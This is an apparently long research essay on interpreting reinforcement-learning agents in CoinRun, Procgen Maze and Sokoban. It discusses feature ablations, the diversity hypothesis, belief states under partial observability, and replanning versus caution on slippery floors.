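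The researchers then compressed the layer's 32 channels into a few features, most of which were close to a single channel. Some features responded to buzzsaws, some to coins and some to enemies moving left. An observer could step through an episode and see which objects raised or lowered the network's estimate.

To check this reading, the team edited the weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen feature. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit each time it failed.

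| Network | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Damaging the buzzsaw feature mainly affected how the agent handled buzzsaws, but it caused fewer failures there than hiding the buzzsaws did. When the original network played with invisible buzzsaws, the agent failed at them in 32.20% of levels. The network must therefore have some way of detecting buzzsaws besides this feature.

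The unedited agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers traced several failures partly to its lack of memory. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared, the agent had jumped too far to avoid it. In another, the platform the agent was about to land on slipped below the screen. An agent that remembered the previous frames could have allowed for both. These cases were hand-picked, and unlucky random choices of action often contributed, so they don't show how many failures memory would have prevented.

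### Variety of levels as a rival explanation

Nearly all the readable features were in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. This layer located objects, whose positions CoinRun randomises. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorised particular arrangements of colours. Its rules are few and fixed, and the later layers contained mixtures of objects that the researchers could not decipher.

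The diversity hypothesis, proposed to explain this pattern, holds that variety in the training levels is necessary and sufficient for readable features. The kind of variety must match the kind of feature. Features that locate objects need varied layouts, for example, while the simpler features of early layers need varied visual patterns. A network trained on only a few levels can succeed by memorising accidental details, but one trained on many has to pick out things that matter in all of them, and people are more likely to have names for those things. "Sufficient" is not meant strictly, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

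To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers independently judged how many of each network's main features made sense. Each average below combines the four sets of judgements for that number of levels.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
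| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

Most of the rise comes between 1,000 and 30,000 levels, roughly the range in which the agents also become reliable on new levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents in other Procgen games may need to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they perform as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

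The judgements were rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear. They considered the hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment also does not separate the variety of training levels from its effect on performance, so features may look sensible simply because the agent is competent.

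If the hypothesis is right, the Sokoban agents' channels may be readable more because the agents trained on 900,000 levels than because the board is visible. The CoinRun results lend this some support, because the network developed readable object features even though most of each level was off screen. But those features describe what is currently on screen, while the path channels in Sokoban represent moves the agent has yet to make. A network that had to remember walls outside its view would need a third kind of feature. The level-count experiment did not test either of the last two kinds, and the CoinRun researchers listed how to interpret recurrent states as an open question.

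Variety and visibility are also hard to separate. Ghosh and colleagues argued that training on few levels itself creates a kind of hidden information. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) applies this idea to Procgen's Maze, where the whole maze is visible from above. The agents learned from recorded moves and then had to solve new mazes. The adaptive agent had several candidate value functions and changed how much it relied on each one during the episode, based on what had happened so far. A conservative agent also had several value functions, but it acted cautiously wherever they disagreed and did not adapt.

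| Agent | New mazes solved after 200 training mazes | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One value function | 24% | 75% |
| Conservative | 23% | 75% |
| Adaptive | 31% | 79% |

The gain at 1,000 mazes is within the reported margins of error, but the gain at 200 is clearer. Remembering earlier events in an episode can therefore help even when the board is fully visible, perhaps more so when there are few training levels. Cutting the number of levels may thus add hidden information in this wider sense as well as reduce variety, which weakens the CoinRun experiment as evidence against the importance of visibility.

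### The maze network

In Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes runs to the empty top-right corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

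The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Its activations depend only on the current maze and the positions of the cheese and mouse. It has no memory of earlier steps and doesn't need any, because the image always shows the whole maze.

Mini and colleagues first tested whether they could predict the mouse's choice without looking inside the network. In about 5,000 mazes, they looked at the decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. Three distances predicted the outcome in 82.4% of cases, whereas always guessing "cheese" would be right in 71.4%. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese still mattered after the team accounted for the walking distance. The mouse seems to be drawn to cheese that is close in a straight line, even when the walking route is long. Similar patterns mostly held in more than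 a dozen other networks, each trained with the cheese in a different region.

The team examined a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations each. They identified by eye 11 channels that were active at the position of the cheese, then replaced the activations of these channels with ones the network had computed for a different maze. The swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. So the channels influence the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry a little other information.

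In one intervention, the team changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting one position in channel 55 to +5.5. This often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. The mouse was easy to steer to targets near the route from its starting corner to the top right, but success fell with distance from that route.

To measure this, Mini and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the direct path to a square. With the cheese removed from 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Because these probabilities multiply along a path, the mouse would complete a direct path of ten steps 1.3% of the time in the first case and 2.6% in the second if every step had the average probability. However, the edits don't account for all of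 either average, because the mouse passes through many squares on its way to the corner even without them.

Moving the actual cheese redirected the mouse better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team did not identify. The results cover only the destination and don't explain how the network finds its way between the walls. The Sokoban explanation covers more, from the first fragment of a route to the next move.

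The maze network also fits the diversity hypothesis imperfectly. Its training mazes varied a great deal but the position of the cheese hardly varied, yet the network has channels that track the cheese all over the maze. This is probably because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so a detector learned in one corner also works elsewhere. If this inference is right, the architecture supplied some of the generality that the training levels lacked. The lack of variety did leave the goal ambiguous, since going to the cheese and going to the corner had nearly always earned the same reward.

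### Procgen's memory mode

Cobbe and colleagues did provide versions of some games that require memory. Their appendix says there are six but names seven.

| Games | Larger world | Other change in memory mode |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, Heist, Miner, Dodgeball | Yes | The agent sees only a small patch around itself |
| CaveFlyer, Jumper | Yes | The generator keeps side paths that don't lead to the goal |
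| CoinRun | Yes | None described |

According to the appendix, agents can solve these levels reliably only by using memory, and the games become "dramatically more difficult". The appendix does not give the size of the patch or the larger worlds.

The larger worlds make sense for testing memory, because a small patch hides little of a small maze, but they prevent a direct comparison with the ordinary game. If an agent trained in memory mode had channels that were harder to interpret than those of an agent trained on ordinary Maze, the restricted view might be the cause, but so might the larger maze. A maze twice as wide has four times as many squares, longer routes, more junctions and a later reward. The memory-mode agent would probably also be less well trained after the same number of steps, and a half-trained network may be hard to interpret in any game.

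Mini and colleagues found that their edits became less effective as the mazes grew, even when the mazes were fully visible. If a researcher repeated the edits in memory mode and found them weaker, they therefore could not tell how much of the loss came from the hidden squares.

The smaller view also changes the frame of reference and the scale, which the appendix doesn't discuss. The patch is centred on the agent, so the network loses the fixed frame that ordinary Maze shares with Sokoban. Ordinary Maze fits a grid of 25 × 25 squares into 64 × 64 pixels, so each square is about 2.6 pixels across. If the image stayed the same size and the patch were 9 squares wide, each square would be about 7 pixels across. The agent would see each square more clearly, and that alone might make its early layers easier to interpret.

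It is unclear whether anyone has studied the internals of an agent trained in memory mode, though researchers have used the mode for other purposes. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023), for example, uses its mazes to test methods that reward an agent for exploring, when the game gives no reward until the agent finds the goal. Such a test can show that an agent copes with the restricted view, but not whether it stores a map, follows walls or remembers its last few turns.

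Size and view are bundled together more by the games' settings than by a limit of the games themselves. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, rebuilt all 16 games with more than 200 adjustable parameters, which slowed them by about 10%. They list the size of the visible region and the dimensions of the map as separate kinds of setting, and their example code changes the visibility in Ninja. They do not demonstrate a smaller view in Maze at its ordinary size, so anyone wanting that comparison would first have to check that the game supports it.

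## How should hiding part of the board change what an agent learns?

Suppose a Sokoban level shows the agent only a 5 × 5 window around itself and greys out all the squares outside it. The boxes, targets, walls and rules stay the same. The mechanism from the visible game would immediately have difficulty, because it starts routes at boxes and targets in view and stops them at walls in view. If training still produces an agent that solves many levels, the agent must have some way of dealing with the grey squares. Three ways seem plausible, and an experimenter would expect to find something different inside the network for each.

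### Three ways to cope with grey squares

The agent might learn a belief over the unseen squares, an estimate of how likely each one is to contain a box, a target or a wall. Indirect evidence can change this estimate. Each level has four boxes, so if the agent has found three, the fourth must be on an unseen square. Every empty square it then uncovers makes the remaining unseen squares more likely to contain that box.

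A last-seen map is simpler and involves no probabilities. It records what each square contained when the agent last saw it and marks the other squares as unknown. It suits Sokoban well because it never goes out of date there. Boxes move only when the agent pushes them, and the 5 × 5 window shows every square that a push affects.

Or the agent might rely on reactive habits that don't require it to know what the grey squares contain. For example, it could follow the walls until a box comes into view, and push a box only when a target is also in view. The CoinRun agent completes nearly all its levels with no memory, although most of each level is off screen. A habit can also store information outside the network. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, warn that a robot policy can store a fact in the robot's pose. Similarly,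 a maze agent could store the fact that it must turn left by walking along the left wall until it reaches the turn.

The predictions below are inferences, and a real agent may combine all three mechanisms.

| Test | Belief | Last-seen map | Reactive habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for a square the agent saw earlier | Accurate | Accurate | Accuracy drops once the square leaves the window |
| Probe for a square the agent has never seen | Graded estimates that change when the agent looks elsewhere | "Unknown", whatever the agent sees elsewhere | No better than a guess from typical levels |
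| Write a box into the activations for a grey square | Behaviour changes as the estimate crosses some threshold | Agent treats the box as real | Little effect |
| Wipe the recurrent state once, then let the agent wait | Agent has to search again | Agent has to search again | Little effect |

A belief and a last-seen map are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. In this version of Sokoban, the last-seen map almost determines the correct belief about the grey squares, and the boxes' starting positions add only faint clues. A powerful probe could therefore compute the probabilities from a stored map even if the network never did. Bush and colleagues faced a similar problem and trained control probes on the bare board. The equivalent control here is a probe trained on the last-seen map, which the experimenter can reconstruct from the episode. There is evidence of a belief only if a probe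 trained on the network's activations does clearly better than this control.

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) starts from the related question of where a recurrent network represents its uncertainty. It proposes dividing the recurrent state into a "location" part for the estimate and a separate part for how uncertain that estimate is. An ordinary recurrent network has no such division, so an experimenter would have to find where the uncertainty is represented, if it is represented at all.

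### Acting on a belief without looking

An agent's behaviour is a poor guide to which mechanism it uses, since an agent can have a perfect belief and still never look around on purpose. QMDP, a rule for choosing actions that dates from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, shows how this can happen. It first solves the fully visible version of the task. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return there from taking action a in state s and playing perfectly afterwards. The rule then averages these values over the belief b:

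π(b) = the action a with the highest value of Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

The average accounts for the agent's present uncertainty. But each Q(s, a) comes from a game in which the agent always sees the state, so the rule assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after one step. An agent following it therefore has no reason to take an action just to gather information. Spaan (2012) notes in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the rule can work very well in some tasks but fails in those that require repeated information gathering.

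The Tiger task shows this error clearly. One of two doors hides a tiger (−100) and the other a treasure (+10), and the agent can listen for an unreliable clue (−1). Assume that opening a door ends the episode and that the discount factor is 0.95. If both doors are equally likely to hide the tiger, opening one is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. QMDP values listening at −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5, because it assumes the agent will know the right door at the next step. It therefore selects listening, but only as a way to let a step pass with little loss. If the agent could also do nothing for a reward of −0.5, QMDP would value that at 9 and select it instead. Doing nothing gives no clue, so the belief would stay at 50:50 and the agent would wait forever.

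A cruder rule picks the most likely state and acts as if it were certain. With a 60% chance that the tiger is on the left, this rule opens the right-hand door, which has an expected return of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. An agent that filled the gaps in a last-seen map with its best guesses would make the same kind of mistake.

Training on reward encourages an agent to look around when that increases reward, so we have no reason to expect a trained agent to follow QMDP exactly, though it might come close. In the Active T-Maze, where the agent has to step away from the goals to see the clue, both kinds of agent that Ni and colleagues tested failed once the maze was long enough. Exploration in masked Sokoban is therefore not a reliable sign that an agent has a belief, since an agent may have one without ever exploring, or may explore every corner only out of a habit of following walls.

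### How large the belief would have to be

Four identical boxes on 64 open squares have 635,376 possible arrangements (64 × 63 × 62 × 61 ÷ 24), and a joint belief needs a probability for each. The h part of a DRC(3,3) agent's recurrent state has 96 channels of 10 × 10 squares, or 9,600 numbers, so it could not list these probabilities separately even if it stored nothing else. Other tasks pose a similar difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning Using Approximate Belief States* (Rodriguez, Parr and Koller) describes learning from belief states as promising for small problems but limited because the computation is intractable.

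A square-by-square belief needs only 64 numbers, each giving the chance that one square contains a box, and these would fit into a single channel. This form also suits a convolutional network, which already stores information by square and applies the same weights everywhere. A convolutional agent that learns a belief may therefore tend to learn it in this form, although nobody seems to have tested this in Sokoban.

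Such a belief loses the correlations between boxes. If each of the 64 squares independently has a 4 in 64 chance of containing a box, the average number of boxes is correct, but the probability of exactly four is only about 20%, so most of the probability goes to boards that cannot occur. Or suppose the agent has worked out that the last box is in one of two squares of a narrow corridor. The corridor is certainly blocked, but an agent that stores 0.5 for each square and treats them as independent would calculate a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance that it is clear, and might try to go through it.

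A DRC agent could partly make up for this because it feeds a pooled summary of each layer into the next tick, and that summary could carry the number of boxes still missing. The correlations also matter less as the agent explores, because squares it has seen are no longer uncertain.

Transformers provide some evidence that networks tend to divide a belief into parts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) examines networks trained to predict sequences produced by several independent processes. For five processes with three states each, a joint belief would need 242 independent numbers, while five separate beliefs would need only 10. The networks learned separate beliefs, each in its own set of directions in the activations, even when they had ample room for the joint one. When the processes were not independent, the networks still learned a separate and less accurate version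 first, then gradually added dimensions to recover the lost accuracy. If a Sokoban agent learned in the same way, it would learn square-by-square estimates first and correlations between squares later, if at all. But these were transformers trained to predict the next symbol, and a convolutional agent trained on reward may behave differently.

### Masked boards and agent-centred views

Two ways of restricting the view can reveal the same squares but place very different demands on the network. A masked board keeps its full size and greys out the squares outside the window. An agent-centred view shows only the window, with the agent always in the middle.

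On a masked board, each square of the recurrent state still corresponds to one square of the level. The DRC agent can therefore remember a wall using almost nothing beyond its existing update, c ← f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j. When the wall's square turns grey, the network keeps the old value by setting f near 1 and i near 0 there.

An agent-centred view breaks this alignment, so everything in memory has to shift by one square whenever the agent moves. The gate f can't do this because it multiplies each square's memory in place. The network would have to shift the stored values with its convolutions, in a direction that depends on the last move, and leave them in place if a wall had blocked that move. A 5 × 5 view also leaves no squares for storing the rest of the board, because a DRC agent's recurrent state has the same width and height as its input. The network would have to encode that information across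 channels in some less obvious way.

An agent whose view is centred on itself might therefore be hard to interpret even if hiding squares didn't add to the difficulty. One way to check is to keep the view centred on the agent but make it large enough to show the whole board. For a 10 × 10 board, a 19 × 19 view includes every square wherever the agent stands.

It also matters whether the window moves. If a mask covered the same corner throughout the episode, the agent could only guess what was there, and researchers could not learn whether it looks around.

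### Walking to think and walking to see

The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle before its first push, apparently to gain time for computation. On a masked board, the same walk would also uncover squares. For either purpose, the walk takes a few steps early in the episode, leaves the boxes in place and leads to a better plan. Spaan describes a similar pattern in a small task from Parr and Russell. Two places look the same, and the best plan is to take one action twice. This returns the agent to where it started, but from what it sees on the way, it can tell which place it is in.

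The waiting experiment from the visible game could help separate the two uses. An agent held still for six steps gets extra computation but no new observations. In the visible game, this removed most of the early cycles. If many more cycles remained on a masked board, the extra ones would probably be for looking. The reverse test gives the agent no extra steps but uncovers the squares that the walk would have revealed. If the walk then disappears, it was probably a search. Neither test fully separates the two uses, because new information gives the agent more to compute, and an agent may well look first and then need extra computation.

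### Beliefs that appear during training

There is good evidence that training increases the information a network holds about the correct belief, even when nothing in the training mentions beliefs. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained agents with five types of recurrent cell on tasks where they could calculate or closely approximate the belief themselves. They then measured the mutual information between the recurrent state h and the belief b, which is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other:

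I(h; b) = the average of log₂ [p(h, b) ÷ (p(h) p(b))]

A separate neural network estimated this mutual information, and the results are averages over four training runs. In a T-Maze with a clue at the start and a corridor of length 50, mutual information and reward rose together. Mutual information reached about 6.5 bits for the best agents, close to the maximum of log₂ 102 = 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the highest possible return.

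These figures are weaker evidence about beliefs than they seem. With reliable moves, an agent that remembers the clue and its own actions can determine the exact state, so the correct belief assigns probability 1 to a single state. A plain record of the facts would score just as high. The 102 states are 51 positions for each of two treasure locations. Position accounts for 5.67 bits and the clue for 1, so an agent could pass the 5-bit mark by counting its steps, even if it forgot the clue.

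Other versions involve real uncertainty. When 30% of moves went in a random direction, the best agents had at least 4.5 bits of mutual information, and its correlation with return was 0.55. The correlation was 0.59 in Mountain Hike, where the agent must climb a mountain using only noisy readings of its altitude.

The most useful result for masked Sokoban comes from adding variables that drift at random and never affect the reward. During training, the recurrent state came to contain more information about the belief for relevant variables and less about the belief for irrelevant ones, and this continued long after the agent had learned the best policy. But with four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the network still held more bits about them than about the relevant state, because there was much more to know about them. A Sokoban agent might likewise have a poor estimate of a distant corner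 that it never needs, so a probe that fails there wouldn't rule out a belief about the squares that matter.

In transformers trained on prediction, researchers have found both the belief and its geometry. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used sequences from small random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. An ideal observer would revise its belief about the unseen state after each symbol, using the usual belief update without actions.

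One of their processes has three states, so every belief is a point in a triangle, and the correct beliefs form a fractal. Linear regression found the same fractal in a two-dimensional plane within the network's 64-dimensional activations. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression did not produce the fractal from any data it was given.

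A belief contains more than a prediction of the next symbol. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who has seen nothing gives 0 and 1 equal chances. An observer who has just seen 0 and then 1 does too, but also knows that the next bit is random and that a 0 will follow it. For a more complicated process with 36 distinct beliefs, the researchers compared distances between points in the activations with distances between the correct beliefs and found an R² of 0.95. Distances between next-symbol predictions gave only 0.31. The belief was spread across several layers and absent from the last one, so probing only the last layer would have missed it.

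Predicting every symbol trains a network to track hidden facts much more strongly than an occasional reward does. Such tasks also have known answers. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which looks for similar shapes in the activations of language models, points out that ordinary text has no ground-truth labels to confirm that a shape represents a belief. A masked puzzle avoids this problem because the experimenter knows what is under the mask.

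### Good play with less than a belief, or more

An agent can act almost perfectly without having learned the ideal belief state. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) studied meta-trained agents, which practise on many related tasks so that they can adapt to a new one within an episode. The six groups of tasks included versions of Tiger and several bandits, where the agent chooses between options with unknown payouts. For each task, the researchers could work out the best possible beliefs and actions.

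Researchers trained one network to translate the agent's internal states into correct beliefs and another to translate the beliefs back. If both translations are accurate and lead to the same behaviour, the agent and the ideal observer are doing equivalent computations. Translating in only one direction is a weaker test. An agent that remembers its whole history contains the belief in a sense, since the translator can calculate the belief from that history, but nobody can recover the history from the belief.

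Agents trained on reward alone came close to the best possible return in the two-armed bandits and the easier versions of Tiger, but the translation from beliefs to recurrent states remained poor. This is probably because histories that should lead to the same belief left the network in different states. If so, the recurrent state mixes the belief with details of the past that no longer matter.

Kuo and colleagues also trained agents with an extra module that predicted the next observation and reward. A narrow layer inside this module matched the ideal beliefs much better in both directions. A layer of the same size in the reward-only agents did not, so narrowness alone doesn't explain the improvement. The module also helped the agents adapt. After training on a Tiger task with 70% reliable clues, agents with the module scored −15.9 when the clues were 80% reliable, while the reward-only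 agents scored −25.6.

The difference was greatest when the agent had to seek information. In one bandit, ten arms give a reward of 1 or 5, and an eleventh gives at most 1 but reveals which arm gives 5. Reward-only agents learned to pull the eleventh arm first but didn't consistently use the information it gave them. QMDP fails in the opposite way, by not seeking the information in the first place.

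Agents can store more than a belief, but they can also manage with much less. Li and colleagues calculate the smallest memory that can reproduce a given expert's behaviour. In one task, a robot finds out early on which of up to 512 masses an object has, but the mass never affects the expert's choice of action. The grasp therefore requires zero bits of memory, and the trained policies stored between 0.00 and 0.10 bits during it. A network that also had to identify the mass stored up to 8.71 bits. In another task, the expert needs to know only which quarter of a range a number falls in, and the policies stored about two bits whether there were 32 possible numbers or 512.

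The training in these tasks penalised stored information, so agents trained without that penalty probably keep more. But a masked Sokoban agent needs to distinguish hidden layouts only when they call for different moves. It may store something like "the way round to the left is blocked" without recording which square blocks it, and probes for the contents of single squares would detect that poorly.

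### Maps in agents that see nothing

The most extreme case of a hidden board comes from Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. They trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses while sensing only their position and heading relative to the start. The agents' LSTM memories had no spatial layout. In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time.

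The blind agents seem to combine habit with memory. They spend most of each episode close to a wall, as a reactive wall-follower would, although the reward favours straight paths. However, agents limited to the latest observation almost never reached the goal, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. The blind agents also took shorter routes than an idealised wall-following algorithm that always knew whether to turn left or right (62.9% of the best possible efficiency, against 46%).

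To look for a map, Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to draw the house's floor plan from the agent's final recurrent state. They scored each drawing by dividing the area where it overlapped the true plan by the total area they covered. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path. The decoder often drew correct walls in places the agent had never visited, for example by adding a second wall parallel to one the agent had followed. These walls may reflect the agent's belief about unseen space, or the decoder may have supplied them itself, because it had also learned what houses are like.

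The maps in the agents' memory recorded detours that looped back on themselves less well than the rest of the route. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents that had a depth camera, and they suspect that sight allows easier solutions. If so, the amount of the board that is hidden matters, and a Sokoban agent with a large window may never need to build a map, even if one with a tiny window does.

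### From decodable to used

Most of these results show that an experimenter can extract a belief or a map from a network, but this is sometimes possible even when the network has learned nothing. Kuo and colleagues could decode correct beliefs fairly accurately from the recurrent states of untrained agents, because even a network with random weights keeps a jumbled record of the past. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a study of transformers trained on the output of interacting processes, reports an R² of at least 0.83 for beliefs read from an untrained network and at least 0.998 after training. A score of 0.83 would look impressive in a study that had no untrained network for comparison.

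Even a large gain over the untrained network doesn't show that the information affects behaviour. To test whether it does, Wijmans and colleagues let a blind agent reach its goal, then gave its final recurrent state to a second agent, which they had trained to make the same journey with such a memory. The second agent's paths were 85.0% efficient, compared with 62.9% for the first. It did equally well on the journey from the goal back to the start, and it took shortcuts through places the first agent had never visited.

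The 22-point difference overstates the value of the memory. Control agents that received an empty memory, or one from an untrained network, scored only 13 points below those with a real memory, so they must have scored about 9 points above the original agent. Those 9 points presumably came from the second round of training. The remaining 13 points show that the memory contains useful information about the house, but not how the original agent used it, because the second agent was itself trained to read the memory.

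*Beliefs in feedback* comes closer to a direct test. It uses belief patching, which intervenes on the part of a network's activations that represents a belief, and describes the beliefs it finds as "causally load-bearing". However, its networks predict sequences and take no actions in a game. The corresponding test for an agent is to change only what its recurrent state encodes about one hidden place and see whether the agent goes somewhere else. This edit is difficult in an LSTM whose memory has no spatial layout. It would be much easier in a DRC agent on a masked board, provided the agent stores information about each square at the corresponding position in its recurrent state.

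## How should random transitions change what an agent learns?

Suppose the whole Sokoban board is visible again, but the floor is slippery, and one move in twenty goes in a direction the agent did not choose. The agent sees where it ends up, so it doesn't need to remember anything. However, a fixed sequence of moves that would solve the level on a normal floor may now fail.

When the outcome of every move is certain, the starting board and the agent's actions determine every later board. An agent that has found the best solution could therefore replay it as a fixed list of moves without looking at the board. The Brute played deterministic Atari games this way. On a slippery floor, the best move at a given step depends on where earlier slips have left the agent and the boxes, so the solution has to be a policy with a response to every board that might come up.

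If each move slips with probability q, a list of n moves runs exactly as written with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.05, this probability is 0.60 for 10 moves and 0.08 for 50. Even with q = 0.01, it is only 0.61 for 50 moves.

### What a slip can do

These figures are too pessimistic for an agent that watches the board, because they assume that every slip ends the plan. The mildest kind of slip leaves the agent where it was. Each move then takes 1 ÷ (1 − q) attempts on average, or about 1.05 when q is 5%. Every route becomes longer by the same proportion, so the shortest route is still the shortest. Unless it runs out of time, the agent only has to repeat the moves that failed.

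A slip usually delays the agent by a step or two, but in Sokoban it can also push a box. Suppose 1 in 20 moves slips, and a slip replaces the chosen move with one of the other three directions, each equally likely. An agent walking past a box is directly beside it for one move, and has a 1 in 60 chance of stepping into it on that move. If this pushes the box against a wall with no target, the level may become unsolvable. The agent is also right behind a box when it finishes a push. If it slips forward while turning away, it pushes the box one square too far, unless there is a wall behind the target.

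Leaving a gap of one square when passing a box usually adds two moves. If a slip into the box would make the level unsolvable, the detour is worthwhile when losing the level reduces the reward by more than 120 times the step penalty. The bonus for finishing is 10 points, so the detour is worthwhile if the step penalty is less than about 0.08 points, ignoring discounting.

### Planning again after each surprise

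One prediction is that the agent will learn the same planner it would have learned without random transitions. It would plan as if every move will succeed, then plan again whenever something else happens. A program that worked this way won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) describe the program in *FF-Replan*. It converts the problem into one without chance and uses an existing planner called FF to find a complete plan. The program follows this plan until it reaches a state outside the plan, then runs FF again from there.

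The version that won in 2004 kept only the most probable result of each action. A later version turns each possible result into a separate action, so it plans as if it could choose which result occurs. This version did not enter the 2006 competition, but when Yoon and colleagues ran it on the competition's 135 problems, it had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of the nine types of problem.

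Both versions handle dead ends poorly, which are states from which the goal cannot be reached. The 2004 results below give the number of successes in 30 attempts.

| Problem | Dead ends | Most probable result only | All results as actions | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, can phone for a spare tyre | No | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving, cannot phone for a spare | Yes | 7 | 7 | 30 |
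| Tower of Hanoi with risky moves | Yes | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Exploding blocks | Yes | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The two driving problems are close to a controlled comparison. In both, the car may get a flat tyre, and only one of two routes has spare tyres along it. A planner that ignores flat tyres, such as FF-Replan, has no reason to prefer that route. This does no lasting harm when the driver can phone for help, but when the driver can't, FF-Replan fails more than three times out of four.

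Dead ends hurt FF-Replan less in 2006, when it succeeded in 82% of attempts at the driving problems. Yoon and colleagues found that many of these problems did not require a careful choice of route, and that the program had been lucky in others. They conclude that it succeeded partly because the competition problems made too little use of chance.

### When replanning loses

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, analysed which problems a replanner handles badly. A summary by treszkai (2018), in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, gives three conditions:

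- There is more than one path to the goal.
- The agent's choice of action affects which path it takes.
- Some choice makes a dead end more or less likely, and the agent could still reach the goal after either option.

The last condition excludes dead ends that are equally likely whatever the agent does. It also excludes dead ends reached only through actions that could never have led to the goal, since even a replanner would not choose those actions.

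A small test problem by Thiébaux and Little (2008) meets all three conditions. A person is stuck on a roof after their ladder has fallen. They can climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall, or call for someone to put the ladder back and then climb down safely. A planner that considers only the most probable result of each action picks the climb without the ladder, because that plan takes one action instead of two. Replanning can't correct this mistake after a fatal fall.

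One remedy is to give each result a penalty of −ln p, where p is its probability, and have the deterministic planner minimise the total penalty. The unaided climb then has a penalty of 0.51 and the ladder has none. But this planner still scores only one chain of events at a time, so it would choose a single 50% chance of success over an option that can succeed in either of two ways, each with a 40% chance, even though the second option works 80% of the time.

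Slippery Sokoban meets the three conditions whenever the agent can choose between walking beside a vulnerable box and going around it. An agent that takes ten steps beside vulnerable boxes in a level has about a 15% chance of accidentally pushing a box at least once. Not every accidental push is fatal, but the agent can clearly gain something by avoiding them. Training on reward should therefore favour some caution over pure replanning, at least when slips can move the agent sideways.

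### How caution might look inside the network

The rival prediction is that the agent will learn safety margins, estimates of value and shorter plans. These changes need not occur together, and the claims below about each are inferences from the published Sokoban mechanism.

Safety margins would be the easiest to learn. The known network draws routes in its path channels and stops them at walls with negative activity. Training could add weaker negative activity beside boxes and along dangerous edges, which would slow the growth of routes through risky squares. Because the network selects among competing routes mainly by which connects first, it would then choose a slightly longer safe route, much as it would with −ln p costs. The agent would look careful but would still draw a single route that assumes every move succeeds.

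Weighing a small risk against a long detour takes more than this, because the agent needs some estimate of how good or bad each result would be. The network already outputs an estimate of future reward, but the known planning mechanism doesn't use it to choose routes. A slippery floor gives training a reason to connect the two. An experimenter could look for this in behaviour before opening the network:

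| Test | Plans as if moves succeed | Fixed safety margin | Weighs results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip would trap a nearby box | Walks beside the box | Keeps away | Keeps away |
| A slip would move the box harmlessly | Walks beside the box | Keeps away | Walks beside the box |
| Avoiding the box takes a very long detour | Walks beside the box | Detours up to some fixed length | Detours only if the loss would be large enough |

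Yoon and colleagues combined planning with weighing possible outcomes. For each possible next action, their program simulated the result several times, ran FF-Replan from each result and averaged the plan lengths. This did significantly better than FF-Replan alone on the exploding blocks. An agent might similarly learn to plan most of its route as if transitions were deterministic, while checking the next move for dangers.

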